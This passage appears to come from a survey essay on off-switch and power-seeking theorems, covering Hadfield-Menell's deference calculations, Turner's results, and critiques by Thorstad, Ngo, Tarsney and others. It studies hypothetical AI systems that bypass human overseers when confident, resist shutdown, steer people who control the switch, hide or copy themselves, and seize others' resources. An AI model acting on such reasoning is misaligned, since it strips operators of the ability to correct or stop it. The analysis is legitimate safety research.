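Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability $p$ and −1 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$ in either case. Acting at once is worth $p-(1-p)$, or $2p-1$. If the robot waits, it gains 1 when the action is good and she lets it proceed, and loses 1 when the action is bad and she fails to stop it:

$$p(1-e)-(1-p)e \;=\; p-e$$

If $p$ is at least 1/2, acting at once is at least as good as switching off. Waiting is then best only if $p-e > 2p-1$, which means $e < 1-p$.

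| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, no errors | Waiting, 3% errors | Waiting, 10% errors | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 5% |

A robot that acts on its own best guess is wrong with probability $1-p$, and the human is wrong with probability $e$. The robot therefore waits if she is wrong less often than it would be. The more confident it is, the more reliable she has to be. (If $p$ is below 1/2, the robot's best guess is that it should switch itself off, and waiting is better if $e$ is below $p$.)

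Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more elaborate model, in which the human rarely makes expensive mistakes. The probability that she lets an action proceed is

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where the $e$ in the formula is the usual mathematical constant. The number $\beta$ measures how noisy her decisions are. When it is close to 0 she almost never errs, and when it is very large she is close to tossing a coin. The robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Under these assumptions, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

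$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the slope of $\pi$, or how quickly the human becomes more willing to let an action proceed as its value rises. $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her decisions tracking the action's value. The second is the loss that overruling the robot would cause if her decisions had nothing to do with that value. Waiting is the uniquely best choice if and only if $\Delta$ is positive.

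For example, if the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, acting at once is worth 1. Waiting for a human who never errs is worth about 1.08. With $\beta=0.25$, she lets an action worth 1 proceed 98% of the time, and waiting is worth about 1.06. With $\beta=1$, she lets it proceed only 73% of the time, and waiting is worth about 0.87, so the robot does better by bypassing her. If the mean is exactly 0, the second term vanishes and the robot should wait however noisy she is, because her decisions are still slightly better than chance and its own belief favors neither acting nor switching off.

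Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the limit with a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. They present this as a case where the robot is right not to defer.

Making robots as uncertain as possible would strengthen their incentive to wait but make them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a designer who builds a robot for customers with varied preferences, each of whom gives the robot a noisy signal of what they want. The robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Beyond that point, extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at picking which action to propose, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

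### Other beliefs and other errors

Normal distributions and this particular pattern of mistakes are convenient for the mathematics, but neither is a natural assumption in general. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, set out to remove both. They treat a human who errs as a perfectly rational player whose goal is sometimes the exact opposite of her real one. This lets them apply ordinary game theory, and the robot's choice then depends on five numbers:

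- $p$, the probability that the action is good (has a value of at least 0)
- $G$, the average gain if it is good
- $L$, the average loss if it is bad, written as a positive number
- $r_G$, the probability that the human lets a good action proceed
- $r_B$, the probability that she stops a bad one

Switching off is worth 0, and the other two options are worth

$$\text{act: } pG-(1-p)L \qquad\quad \text{wait: } p\,r_G\,G-(1-p)(1-r_B)L$$

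(The theorem as printed has a slip in the last term of the formula for waiting. The version here follows its proof.) Waiting is better than acting at once if

$$(1-p)\,r_B\,L \;>\; p\,(1-r_G)\,G$$

The left side is the average loss the human prevents, and the right side is the average gain she blocks by mistake. Waiting is the best option only if it is also worth more than 0, the value of switching off.

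This condition shows how much the earlier 5% threshold depended on equal stakes. If the robot still has a 95% chance of gaining 1 but a bad action loses 10 instead of 1, waiting is better than acting at once as long as the human errs less than about 34% of the time. If a bad action loses only 0.1, the human must err less than about 0.5% of the time for waiting to be better. In the second hotel example, where the robot is 90% sure, Neth puts the threshold at around 1.2%.

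Wängberg and colleagues claim that the five numbers are enough for any belief and any pattern of errors, but this holds only if the human's chance of erring doesn't depend on how much is at stake, either among good actions or among bad ones. Suppose the action is worth either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and she always approves it when it is worth 3 and always stops it when it is worth 1. Waiting is worth 1.5. The formula gives 1 because it multiplies her 50% approval rate by the average gain of 2, which doesn't account for her erring only when less is at stake. The noisy human of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also errs more often when less is at stake. The formula is correct if $r_G$ is instead defined as the share of the total expected gain that she lets through, here 75%, and $r_B$ as the share of the total expected loss that she prevents.

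### What the model assumes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model that stands in for more complicated situations, with many people and machines, deception and events that unfold over time. They expect its main lesson to hold in those situations too. This is a conjecture about the world, and no theorem in the paper covers it. The theorems themselves rely on the following assumptions:

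- The robot makes one decision. Nothing happens afterwards, so going off costs it only the value of this one action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequences of decisions to future work.
- The robot and the human have the same objective. The robot maximises her actual utility, about which it is uncertain, and not some substitute that its designers wrote down.
- The human knows what the action is worth. In the main theorem she always decides correctly. In the other results she can err, but the robot knows how likely each error is. *The Off-Switch Game* gives the robot no private information that would change her decision, while *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* allows for it.
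- Oversight is free. Asking takes no time, uses no resources and doesn't make the action less valuable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* adds a cost for messages.
- The robot's belief is well founded. The first part of the main theorem holds for any belief, but the second fails if the robot has wrongly ruled out that its action could be harmful. With a human who errs, the robot's choice depends on the details of its belief. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists calibrated uncertainty, meaning probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true, among the conditions for deference.
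- The robot maximises expected utility. If it hears the human's answer and then chooses for itself, Good's theorem also requires it to be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability.
- The human's decision is the only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and only then decide whether to act.

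## Three views of what these results say about AI

Most people who argue about these theorems accept the proofs but disagree about what they imply for current and future AI systems. Some writers treat the theorems as real evidence about future AI. Others treat them as conditional statements that imply little without further premises about an agent's goals and how it came to have them. A third group thinks the theorems have hardly any bearing on real systems, and Turner, who led the work on power-seeking, has moved much of the way towards that view since 2021.

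### The theorems as evidence about future AI

Turner and colleagues wrote their paper partly to settle an older dispute. Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested that highly intelligent agents would seek power. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied in 2019 that AI "never needed to evolve" and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate each other. The theorems bear on this reply because their agents have no instincts, only a reward for each state and a policy that earns as much reward as possible. In environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions still make it optimal for these agents to avoid being shut down.

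The theorems are best suited to refuting the claim that only an evolved instinct could make a machine avoid shutdown, because one clear example of an agent without instincts that avoids shutdown is enough to disprove it. They don't refute the weaker claim that systems without such instincts are less likely to avoid shutdown in practice.

In their discussion section, Turner and colleagues imagine a real-world agent that maximises average reward for some objective, and designers who plan to deactivate it if it misbehaves. They write that the plan might not work because "average-optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They admit that learned policies are rarely optimal, but note that reinforcement learning researchers try to bring them closer to the optimum, and they expect their key conclusions to generalise. On this view, current engineering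 is moving towards the agents in the theorems, even if it never fully reaches them.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the theorems a smaller role in a longer argument. As Thorstad sets it out, Carlsmith holds that by 2070:

1. people will be able to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, at a price they can afford;
2. they will have strong incentives to build them;
3. aligned systems (roughly, ones whose goals match what people want) will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
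4. some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways;
5. the problem will grow until humanity has lost all power;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. If power helps with most goals, then most misaligned systems have a reason to seek it, and it is hard to find useful goals that power would not help with. In a talk about the argument, Carlsmith mentioned the formal results last among his reasons. He summarised them by saying that for a large class of objectives "there's a strong reason for a system optimizing those objectives" to reach states that offer it many more options.

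The summary keeps the assumption that the system optimises, but the word "strong" goes beyond the theorems. They count how many reward functions in an orbit favour each option, regardless of the margin. Suppose that Off has a reward of 0.50 and the best alternative 0.51. This reward function counts in full towards shutdown avoidance, although an agent that accepted shutdown would lose only about 2% of its average reward. A small obstacle or slightly imperfect training could change what an agent with this reward function does.

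Carlsmith's argument would survive without the theorems because his informal reasons would remain. The theorems matter partly because of whom they persuade. In an online reply to Turner, one researcher reported often pointing colleagues at DeepMind to the paper, because machine-learning researchers take a formal conference paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay. That is a sensible way to start a conversation, but it also means that many readers first meet the idea of instrumental convergence through a paper whose title is much simpler than its theorems.

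Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, builds a design proposal on the other family of results in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). His diagnosis is close to Omohundro's. He argues that a machine with a fixed objective will protect its own operation, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and will use any means the objective fails to rule out. In one of his examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given everyone alive several kinds of tumour because that is the fastest way to run the trials.

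He proposes replacing fixed objectives with a design in which a machine aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and learns about them from human behaviour. The off-switch theorem is his main evidence that such a machine would treat its operators differently from one with a fixed objective. All three parts are necessary for this, since uncertainty alone would not change how the machine treats them.

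Russell draws on both families of results to argue that machines sure of their goals have reasons to resist shutdown, and that the right kind of uncertainty about those goals gives them reasons to accept it. The off-switch theorem supports the second claim only for machines that already have the structure he describes. The theorem has no bearing on how to build a capable system with that structure, or how to check that training has produced it.

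Aaron Clark also uses both families, in *The Veto Variable*, from August 2026. Clark considers an agent whose goal is "settled". It believes that human intervention has no corrective value, because people can neither teach it anything useful about its goal nor catch mistakes that it would otherwise make. If its goal is worth $X^*$ when nobody intervenes, people intervene with probability $v$, and an intervention costs it $L$ on average, then the agent can expect

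$$X^* - vL$$

In a made-up example, an agent's goal is worth 100, and there is a 10% chance that people will intervene, which would reduce that value by 80, so the expected value is 92. If people become half as willing to intervene, the chance falls to 5% and the expected value rises to 96. The agent gains from this whatever its goal is, as long as intervention would reduce the goal's value. Clark thinks that benign goals offer only partial protection. An agent that truly aims at human welfare can't gain by killing everyone, but it might still gain by steering the few people who control the switch.

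For an agent that isn't settled, the result can reverse. Suppose it expects its overseers to catch errors that would otherwise lower its payoff by 12. Oversight then gives it a net gain of 12 − 8 = 4, so it has a reason to keep the switch working. Clark places the off-switch results in this category and repeats their conditions about well-founded beliefs and a rational human.

*The Veto Variable* is unusually careful about what the power-seeking theorems establish. Clark notes that they concern "most" reward functions under symmetry assumptions, and uses them only as supporting evidence that incentives of this kind are typical. The paper derives its own claim separately. Clark calls that claim "nearly analytic" once its conditions are attached, meaning that it is close to true by definition, and adds that an incentive without a known size is not a prediction. As a result, the argument depends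 almost entirely on whether real systems will be settled, which Clark describes as contested and partly untested.

### The theorems as conditional statements

The 2021 paper also supports a more cautious reading. Turner and colleagues deny that they have proved anything about hypothetical superintelligent agents. Near the end, they explain that someone who knows nothing about an agent's reward function should expect it to encourage power-seeking if the environment meets the theorems' conditions. But they note that in practice designers generally try to choose a good reward function, though they may find it hard to choose one without bad incentives.

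A calculation shows how much depends on this. In the orbit from Thorstad's example, shutdown gives a lower average reward than some alternative for 1,210 of the 1,680 members, or 72%. Suppose that designers who want an agent to accept shutdown manage to give it such a goal with probability $s$, and that when they fail, the goal is a random member of the orbit. An agent that maximises average reward will then avoid shutdown with a probability of

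$$0.72 \times (1-s)$$

This is about 65% if the designers succeed 10% of the time and about 7% if they succeed 90% of the time. The theorem helps explain why the first factor is large, but it doesn't help determine $s$. The calculation also assumes, beyond the theorem, that a failed attempt produces a random member of the orbit. That is probably a poor assumption, since failures tend to resemble what the designers were aiming for.

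People who read the theorems this way look for premises that would fill such gaps. Krakovna and Kramar replace the full range of reward functions with the goals compatible with an agent's training, and argue that an agent with one of those goals is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power often predicts little on its own about what an agent will do, but expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, evidence that weak systems do or don't seek power may not settle whether strong ones would.

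The off-switch results suit this reading even better, because many of their conditions are explicit in the model. Whether a robot defers to the human depends on what it believes, how often the human errs and what is at stake. Neth questions two further conditions, that the robot values learning what the human wants and that it is certain to learn it. The theorem is still true, but the practical question changes from whether uncertain machines will defer to whether a particular machine, with a particular operator, meets the conditions.

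The conditional reading helps researchers identify what they need to find out. But it can also be too easy to settle for. Almost any theorem is informative if one adds enough premises, and the conclusions may then come entirely from those premises. Critics start from roughly this objection.

### The theorems as a poor guide to real systems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, holds that an argument for existential catastrophe needs the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue some value so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He argues that the theorems fall short of this claim in five ways. They tend to establish something else, such as that agents keep their options open. They treat agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement-learning models to describe. They assume almost nothing about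 the agents' designers. Some of the threats they describe may have easy technical fixes, and the agents they model lack moral understanding or motivation.

Thorstad allows that someone could answer each of these with a further argument, but he replies that the argument would have to draw substantially on the mathematics. Otherwise the theorems "will not be doing much to advance the argument beyond its existing state". This is his best point, and it applies to the conditional reading as much as to the bolder one. If a case for AI risk consists of claims about what goals training produces, how single-mindedly systems pursue them, and how much power they could get, then the theorem may add nothing to the case.

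In the current version of his critique, Thorstad also doubts the informal case, and suggests that the theorems became popular because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people. That may explain some of their appeal, but it doesn't fit Carlsmith very well, since he put his informal reasons first. Thorstad's suggestion also understates what a theorem can add. Omohundro's chess robot already shows why one goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown. The theorems make a modest advance on this by specifying environments in which the same is true of at least half of the goals in any orbit, up to ties.

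Other critics object to relying on optimal policies at all. In an online exchange with Turner, the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who posts as ricraz, argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world is impossibly complex and would need infinite computing power. An optimal policy for a small environment is a lookup table, which Ngo compared to a "cheat sheet" that gives the same answers as skill in simple cases without being skill. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in the computer game StarCraft but could still make useful claims about AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing it, such as that it wouldn't take over the world.

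Turner answered at the time that one has to start with a simplified problem, as physicists start with a spherical cow. Ngo replied that simplified models can also leave people understanding less than before, and gave behaviourism in psychology as an example. Turner then offered a way of using optimal policies without assuming that any real agent has one. He wrote that he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him win in two moves. Similarly, he argued, people given a randomly chosen goal can usually think of a better way to pursue it than dying, so a superintelligent agent can too.

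This is a good argument about highly capable agents that have a goal and plan for it. Ngo still objected that training may not produce such agents. A network with random starting weights, trained on a random reward function, would probably get stuck early and never form anything like a goal. He also thought that the goals agents learn might be distributed very differently from the reward functions people can write down.

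The same doubt applies to the off-switch game. If training doesn't produce systems with beliefs and goals like those of the game's robot, a proof about the robot gives no more reason to expect those systems to defer than the power-seeking theorems give to expect them to resist. Critics who reject the power-seeking theorems on these grounds can't consistently take reassurance from the off-switch game.

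### How Turner's own claims changed

Turner's public statements about his results have shifted several times, and people on all sides quote them without dates. His first post on power-seeking, from 2019, was titled *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*. After Shah and Kosoy showed him that he had misinterpreted one of the theorems, he said he would soften the post's language. He knew of no mistake in the proofs, and expected the problem mostly to affect how he presented the work to other AI researchers: "we'd just be a little less aggressive in the claims". A later post refers to the first one as *Seeking Power Is Often Robustly Instrumental In MDPs*, with "often" in place of "provably".

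The paper also changed between versions. The second version included Theorem 49, glossed as "optimal farsighted agents will usually acquire resources". By the seventh version, in June 2021, this had become a conjecture about accumulating resources, which also appears in the published paper.

The range of goals that the theorems covered grew over time. An early abstract covered a class of "neutral" distributions over reward functions. The June 2021 abstract claimed that, for most prior beliefs about an agent's reward function, one should expect optimal policies to seek power in the environments studied. The published abstract says that most reward functions make it optimal to seek power by keeping options open. The published version is the safest because it only counts reward functions and does not predict the behavior of any particular agent.

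One critic, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper and its earlier versions, wrote that nobody should cite it as formal proof of a core argument about AI alignment. The critic added that it covers only one of Bostrom's convergent goals, self-preservation, and that its title suggests more. Turner agreed with the advice about citation but thought it was out of date. He wrote that by then he had hedged his claims more carefully than most work he could recall, and that "at some point, you're hedging too much".

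A year later, Turner (2022) made a bolder claim in the abstract of his doctoral thesis: "since most agent goals conflict with ours, the agent would very probably resist correction". The theorems don't show that most agent goals conflict with ours, because they don't model human goals. A count of reward functions also isn't enough to support "very probably", which treats the agent's goal as if it had been drawn at random. The published paper had warned against this by mentioning that designers try to choose good reward functions.

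In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli moved away from optimal agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They wrote that the real world is not fully observable, "nor must trained agents be even approximately reward-optimal", and studied decision-makers that range from optimal to random. Their theorems depend on retargetability, meaning that someone can switch a procedure from one set of outcomes to another by permuting its input parameters. Turner has since called this a healthy step, because he regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. He also thinks the 2022 paper, unlike its predecessor, has a chance of applying to realistic agents and training.

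Turner has updated the 2021 paper as well, and its abstract exists in two versions. The conference version describes agents that seek power "in pursuit of the objectives we specify for them", while the preprint has "in pursuit of their objectives". Only the first wording implies that an agent's objective is whatever its designers specified. Turner now rejects that idea, having come to think that trained agents do not optimise reward.

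His strongest retractions concern the posts and the exchange with Ngo. He has added a warning to the top of one post that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that he expects it to harm readers' intuitions unless they first understand why reward is not the optimisation target. In a note added to the exchange, he wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that ignoring him was "a serious error and made my work way less impactful".

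In the same note, Turner said that we can still learn interesting things from the theorems. He now applies them to the goals that a system might represent and plan with internally, rather than to the reward function its designers use in training. So he hasn't fully adopted Thorstad's position, but the application he kept needs evidence that trained systems have such goals. His change of mind is weak evidence on its own, and Ngo's reasons would be just as strong if Turner had never accepted them.

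### Where the views part

Four questions separate these positions:

1. **Does POWER mean power over people?** Carlsmith's fourth step is about power over humans, and the theorems are about an agent's options. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.
2. **Do results about optimal policies apply to trained agents?** In 2021 Turner and his co-authors expected their conclusions to carry over. Ngo thought that optimal policies were the wrong thing to study, and Krakovna and Kramar tried to supply the missing link through the goals that training allows.
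3. **Does "most reward functions" describe the goals that an AI would have?** Designers don't choose at random, but they don't always get what they choose. The answer determines how much a majority within an orbit matters.
4. **Will an uncertain agent always let itself be switched off?** Russell's proposal needs deference to hold widely enough to design around. The theorem establishes it for a robot that meets certain conditions, and critics such as Neth doubt that capable machines would reliably meet them.

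## Whether POWER means power over people

Turner and colleagues began their 2021 paper with a hypothesis from earlier writers that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power in pursuit of their goals. They then wrote, "Such power-seeking agents might gain power over humans," and cited Marvin Minsky's old worry that an agent tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet, and everyone on it, into computing resources. In the first sentence, "power" means the ability to achieve one's goals, which POWER measures, but in the second it means control over other people, which POWER does not measure.

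Carlsmith also moves from power in general to power over people, but over a longer argument. In a 2022 passage that Tarsney quotes, he writes that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition". This is true if power is the ability to accomplish objectives. But the fourth step of his argument is about systems that seek power over humans, which is not useful by definition and helps only if people stand in the way of an objective or hold something that would serve it. The passage's qualification, "other things equal", covers costs but not the difference between the two kinds of power. Gallow, whom Tarsney also quotes, makes the related complaint that some definitions turn the claim that power is useful into a tautology, which makes it easy to establish but uninteresting.

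"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021) conjectures that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", and its conclusion mentions "perhaps monopolizing resources". But in the discussion section, two paragraphs after the conjecture, Turner and colleagues write that they "do not yet formally understand" whether seeking POWER usually leaves others with less power, or under what conditions. Anyone who cites the paper for the conjecture should also cite this caveat.

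### One agent in a fixed world

The theorems concern an MDP with a single agent. Any people in the environment appear only as part of the rule that gives the next state. If a guard stops the robot in 30% of its attempts to leave a building, the model represents the guard as a 30% chance of staying inside. The guard has no goals or POWER in the model. The formula for POWER averages what the agent could achieve, regardless of who else gains or loses.

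An invented example shows what this leaves out. A robot and a farmer live in a valley. The robot can use two sites, and the farmer has a house and two fields. The robot makes one irreversible choice, then settles at whichever available site it likes best. It can leave things as they are, build a bridge to two unclaimed sites that both can use, or fence off the farmer's fields for itself. Each site's reward is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so an agent that can step to any of *n* sites and stay there has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1). The table applies the same formula to the farmer, assuming there is room for both at the new sites and she doesn't care where the robot is.

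| Robot's choice | Sites open to the robot | Robot's POWER | Sites open to the farmer | Farmer's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Build the bridge | 4 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Fence off her fields | 4 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |

The bridge and the fence give the robot exactly the same POWER, and the theorems don't distinguish between them. Swapping certain states turns the robot's options after the bridge into its options after the fence, and vice versa, so in every orbit exactly as many reward functions favour the bridge as favour the fence. A state describes the whole situation, including the fence and the bridge, so the robot could end up in any of ten states. If it maximises average reward and all ten rewards are random, it builds the bridge 40% of the time, fences off the fields 40% of the time and does nothing 20% of the time.

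The robot raises its POWER 80% of the time, and the farmer loses in half of those cases. The proportion is half only because the example gives the robot one harmless way to gain options and one harmful way. With nine equally good harmless ways, the farmer would lose in a tenth of those cases. The proportion depends on how many of the ways to gain options involve taking what other people have, not on POWER. The example is still not reassuring, because a randomly chosen goal gives the robot no reason to avoid the fence.

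POWER also includes abilities that hardly anyone would call power. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one of a person's possible policies is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that person has the power to win. Similarly, some sequence of messages might persuade an official to do almost anything, and an optimal agent with an internet connection would send it. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a variant that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows how to find. In their example, the agent can reach five final states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the starting state's standard POWER is 5/6. Under the variant, it is 1/2 for a beginner that acts at random and 3/4 for an agent that can find only the three easy states. Power over people in the ordinary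 sense is closer to the variant, since a ruler has to know how to get people to obey.

### Premise shifting

Thorstad calls a more general form of this gap "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would permanently disempower humanity, but he thinks the theorems most naturally support the premise that an agent whose goals would, if achieved, disempower humanity will probably resist being switched off. This premise helps the argument by answering the objection that people could simply turn off a dangerous system. But it assumes that a dangerous system exists, so it can't also be the reason to expect one.

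This reconstruction is narrower than the mathematics. Corollary 6.14, the result about ending up somewhere other than shutdown, covers every reward function in an orbit, and very few of these have anything to do with people. If it carried over to real agents, many systems with harmless goals would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, which would already put them in conflict with their operators. Thorstad is still right that avoiding shutdown falls well short of permanently disempowering humanity.

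Thorstad considers the argument that a tendency to keep options open could lead an agent to disempower people. The agent might need as many resources as possible, both to widen its choices and to stop people from narrowing them. Following Gallow, Thorstad answers that disempowering people may itself close off options, since it leaves the agent with fewer agents to interact with. He adds that an agent can be biased towards preserving its options without being biased towards making them as safe as possible. Even an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe to preserve them.

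The other argument is that accumulating POWER in itself makes an agent dangerous. Thorstad replies that having more POWER only means being better placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. The theorems are equally compatible with an agent that puts itself in the best position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. This reply is stronger than the one about options because it doesn't depend on guessing what an agent would find useful.

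Thorstad's 2024 paper also contrasts POWER with three notions of human disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales. People are *dominated* if artificial agents have illegitimate power over them, *incapacitated* if they lose the power to construct a flourishing life, and *disenfranchised* if they lose the ability to influence the key decisions that shape civilisation. Bales argues that disempowerment in many of these senses would not be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad goes further and doubts that the theorems make any of the three likely. He points out that an agent can seek power by shutting itself down, if it regards shutdown as best. This is true of an agent with that goal, but it doesn't contradict the theorems, which are about most members of an orbit.

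The three notions also differ in the valley example. The fence is a form of domination, and it incapacitates the farmer if one house is not enough for a good life, but she keeps her vote. Her POWER is closest to a measure of incapacitation, because it averages over the goals she might have, but it can miss domination completely. Suppose the robot takes control of every gate in the valley and leaves them all open. The farmer can go wherever she could before, so her POWER is still 0.75 as long as the calculation holds the robot's behaviour fixed. But she now depends on the robot to keep the gates open. Even a theorem that tracked the POWER of every person affected would therefore leave out part of what people fear from AI.

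### Finite resources and the off switch

The best argument for a link between POWER and power over people rests on who owns resources now. Suppose the robot's reward depends only on which site it ends up in, and it has 2 sites while people hold 100. If all the rewards are random, the best site belongs to somebody else 98% of the time. If the robot had 100 sites and people had 2, the figure would be 2%. A new AI system is more like the robot with 2 sites. People control nearly all the land, energy and computing power it could use, so to gain more than it starts with, it has to get it from them somehow.

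The calculation doesn't determine whether the robot would share the site, buy it, earn access to it or take it, and only some of these leave the owner worse off. Which is easiest depends on how well people can defend what they have, and the model contains no defenders. This part of the case also weakens as the agent gets richer. An agent with access to 100 sites would raise its POWER from about 0.9901 to 0.9903 by taking the last 2, and for most goals a small penalty or a mild dislike of taking things would outweigh that gain. An agent whose goal always benefits from more resources, such as making as many of something as possible, would want the last 2 sites as much as any others, but a reward function that assigns random numbers to states seldom has that form.

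The off switch connects the agent's options to people more directly. While the operators can press it, the agent can do other things only if they leave it alone. To stay on against their wishes, the agent has to stop them from using the switch, which takes away a power they had. This is a real conflict over power, even if the agent has no interest in anything the operators own.

However, the operators lose control over only one machine. This would lead to control over people only if the agent found that the surest way to stay on was to remove everybody's ability to threaten it, including their ability to build a rival system or try again later. Thorstad concedes that the argument would succeed if agents saw humanity's complete disempowerment as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Agents might instead copy themselves elsewhere, hide, or become so useful that nobody wants to switch them off. All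 of these count equally as avoiding the terminal state in Turner and colleagues' theorems.

### When absolute power is within reach

Tarsney defines power without using MDPs. His agent moves through a decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy assigns a probability to every outcome, and he calls this assignment a lottery. An agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, and a random process generates its goals. The process favours no outcome in advance, gives every possible goal some chance, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

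Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to take one choice than another if the first gives it every lottery the second would, and some more besides. He also proves that if the first choice's range is wider in every direction, so that the agent can improve on the smaller set whatever it wants, the agent takes that choice with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival fits this pattern with some idealisation, because a surviving agent can usually imitate a destroyed one by doing nothing. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore. Money and energy fit less neatly, since they may not help with every goal.

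Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the account often can't rank such options by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On the first path, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. On the second, it can choose a favourite, which then has a 50% chance, while the rest have about 17% each. An agent that likes every outcome but one should take the first path and rule out the bad one, because the second path would leave about a 17% chance of it. An agent that cares about a single outcome should take the second path, which gives that outcome a 50% chance instead of 33%. Which path gives more useful power therefore depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all situations can avoid this problem.

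The problem disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other situation offers it higher expected utility, whatever its goals are. How much risk it would take depends on its current prospects. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. If its present prospects are worth 0.5, it should try for absolute power whenever the chance of failure is below 50%. If they are worth 0.95, the chance of failure must be below 5%. An attempt that would only improve its prospects from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth making if the chance of failure is below about 17%. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, so the prediction doesn't require absolute power to be attainable.

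For this reason Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with superhuman abilities and a good chance of gaining such power than about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to it and trying is dangerous. He adds, as the calculation also suggests, that agents that are already well off have little reason to try. So the same capable system might be safe or dangerous depending on how well it expects to do if it leaves things as they are.

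Even absolute power in Tarsney's sense does not always come at other people's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would accept any topping one of them suggested. Each can bring about any outcome with certainty, so they all have absolute power at once. If two of them refused to defer and insisted on different toppings, at most one could be sure of getting their way. Tarsney therefore finds it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer, and that an agent seeking power will then, to some extent, seek to disempower others. He leaves it to future work to identify these circumstances formally.

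### POWER in games with several agents

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) had already extended the definition to games in which each player has its own goals. midco is Jacob Stavrianos, and TurnTrout is Turner, who mentored the project. The paper defines a player's POWER as the best result the player could get while the others keep their current strategies, averaged over the goals the player might have. On a team project, for instance, a member has high POWER if the others would carry out any request and low POWER if they would sabotage it.

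Their main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. The players' POWER then adds up to at least that total, because the best each player could get is at least what it actually gets. The two sums are equal at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy.

Consider a game in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 point if the coins match, and the other wins 1 point if they differ. Suppose both show heads 75% of the time. The matching player could win 75% of the time by always showing heads, and the other could win 75% of the time by always showing tails, so each has a POWER of 0.75, for a total of 1.5. Now the matching player learns to show heads and tails equally often. Its own POWER stays at 0.75, because that depends on how its opponent plays,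 but the opponent's falls to 0.5. If the opponent does the same, both have 0.5 and the total is 1. Between opponents, then, a player who improves reduces the other's POWER, and their total POWER is highest when both play badly.

The result describes precisely how POWER becomes scarce, but it assumes that the players are in conflict. In a constant-sum game, the players' interests are completely opposed by definition, whereas people and an AI system would normally share some interests and differ over others. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, gives only a partial explanation of why POWER isn't scarce when all players receive the same payoff. It hypothesizes a more general relationship, with shared and opposed payoffs as the two extremes.

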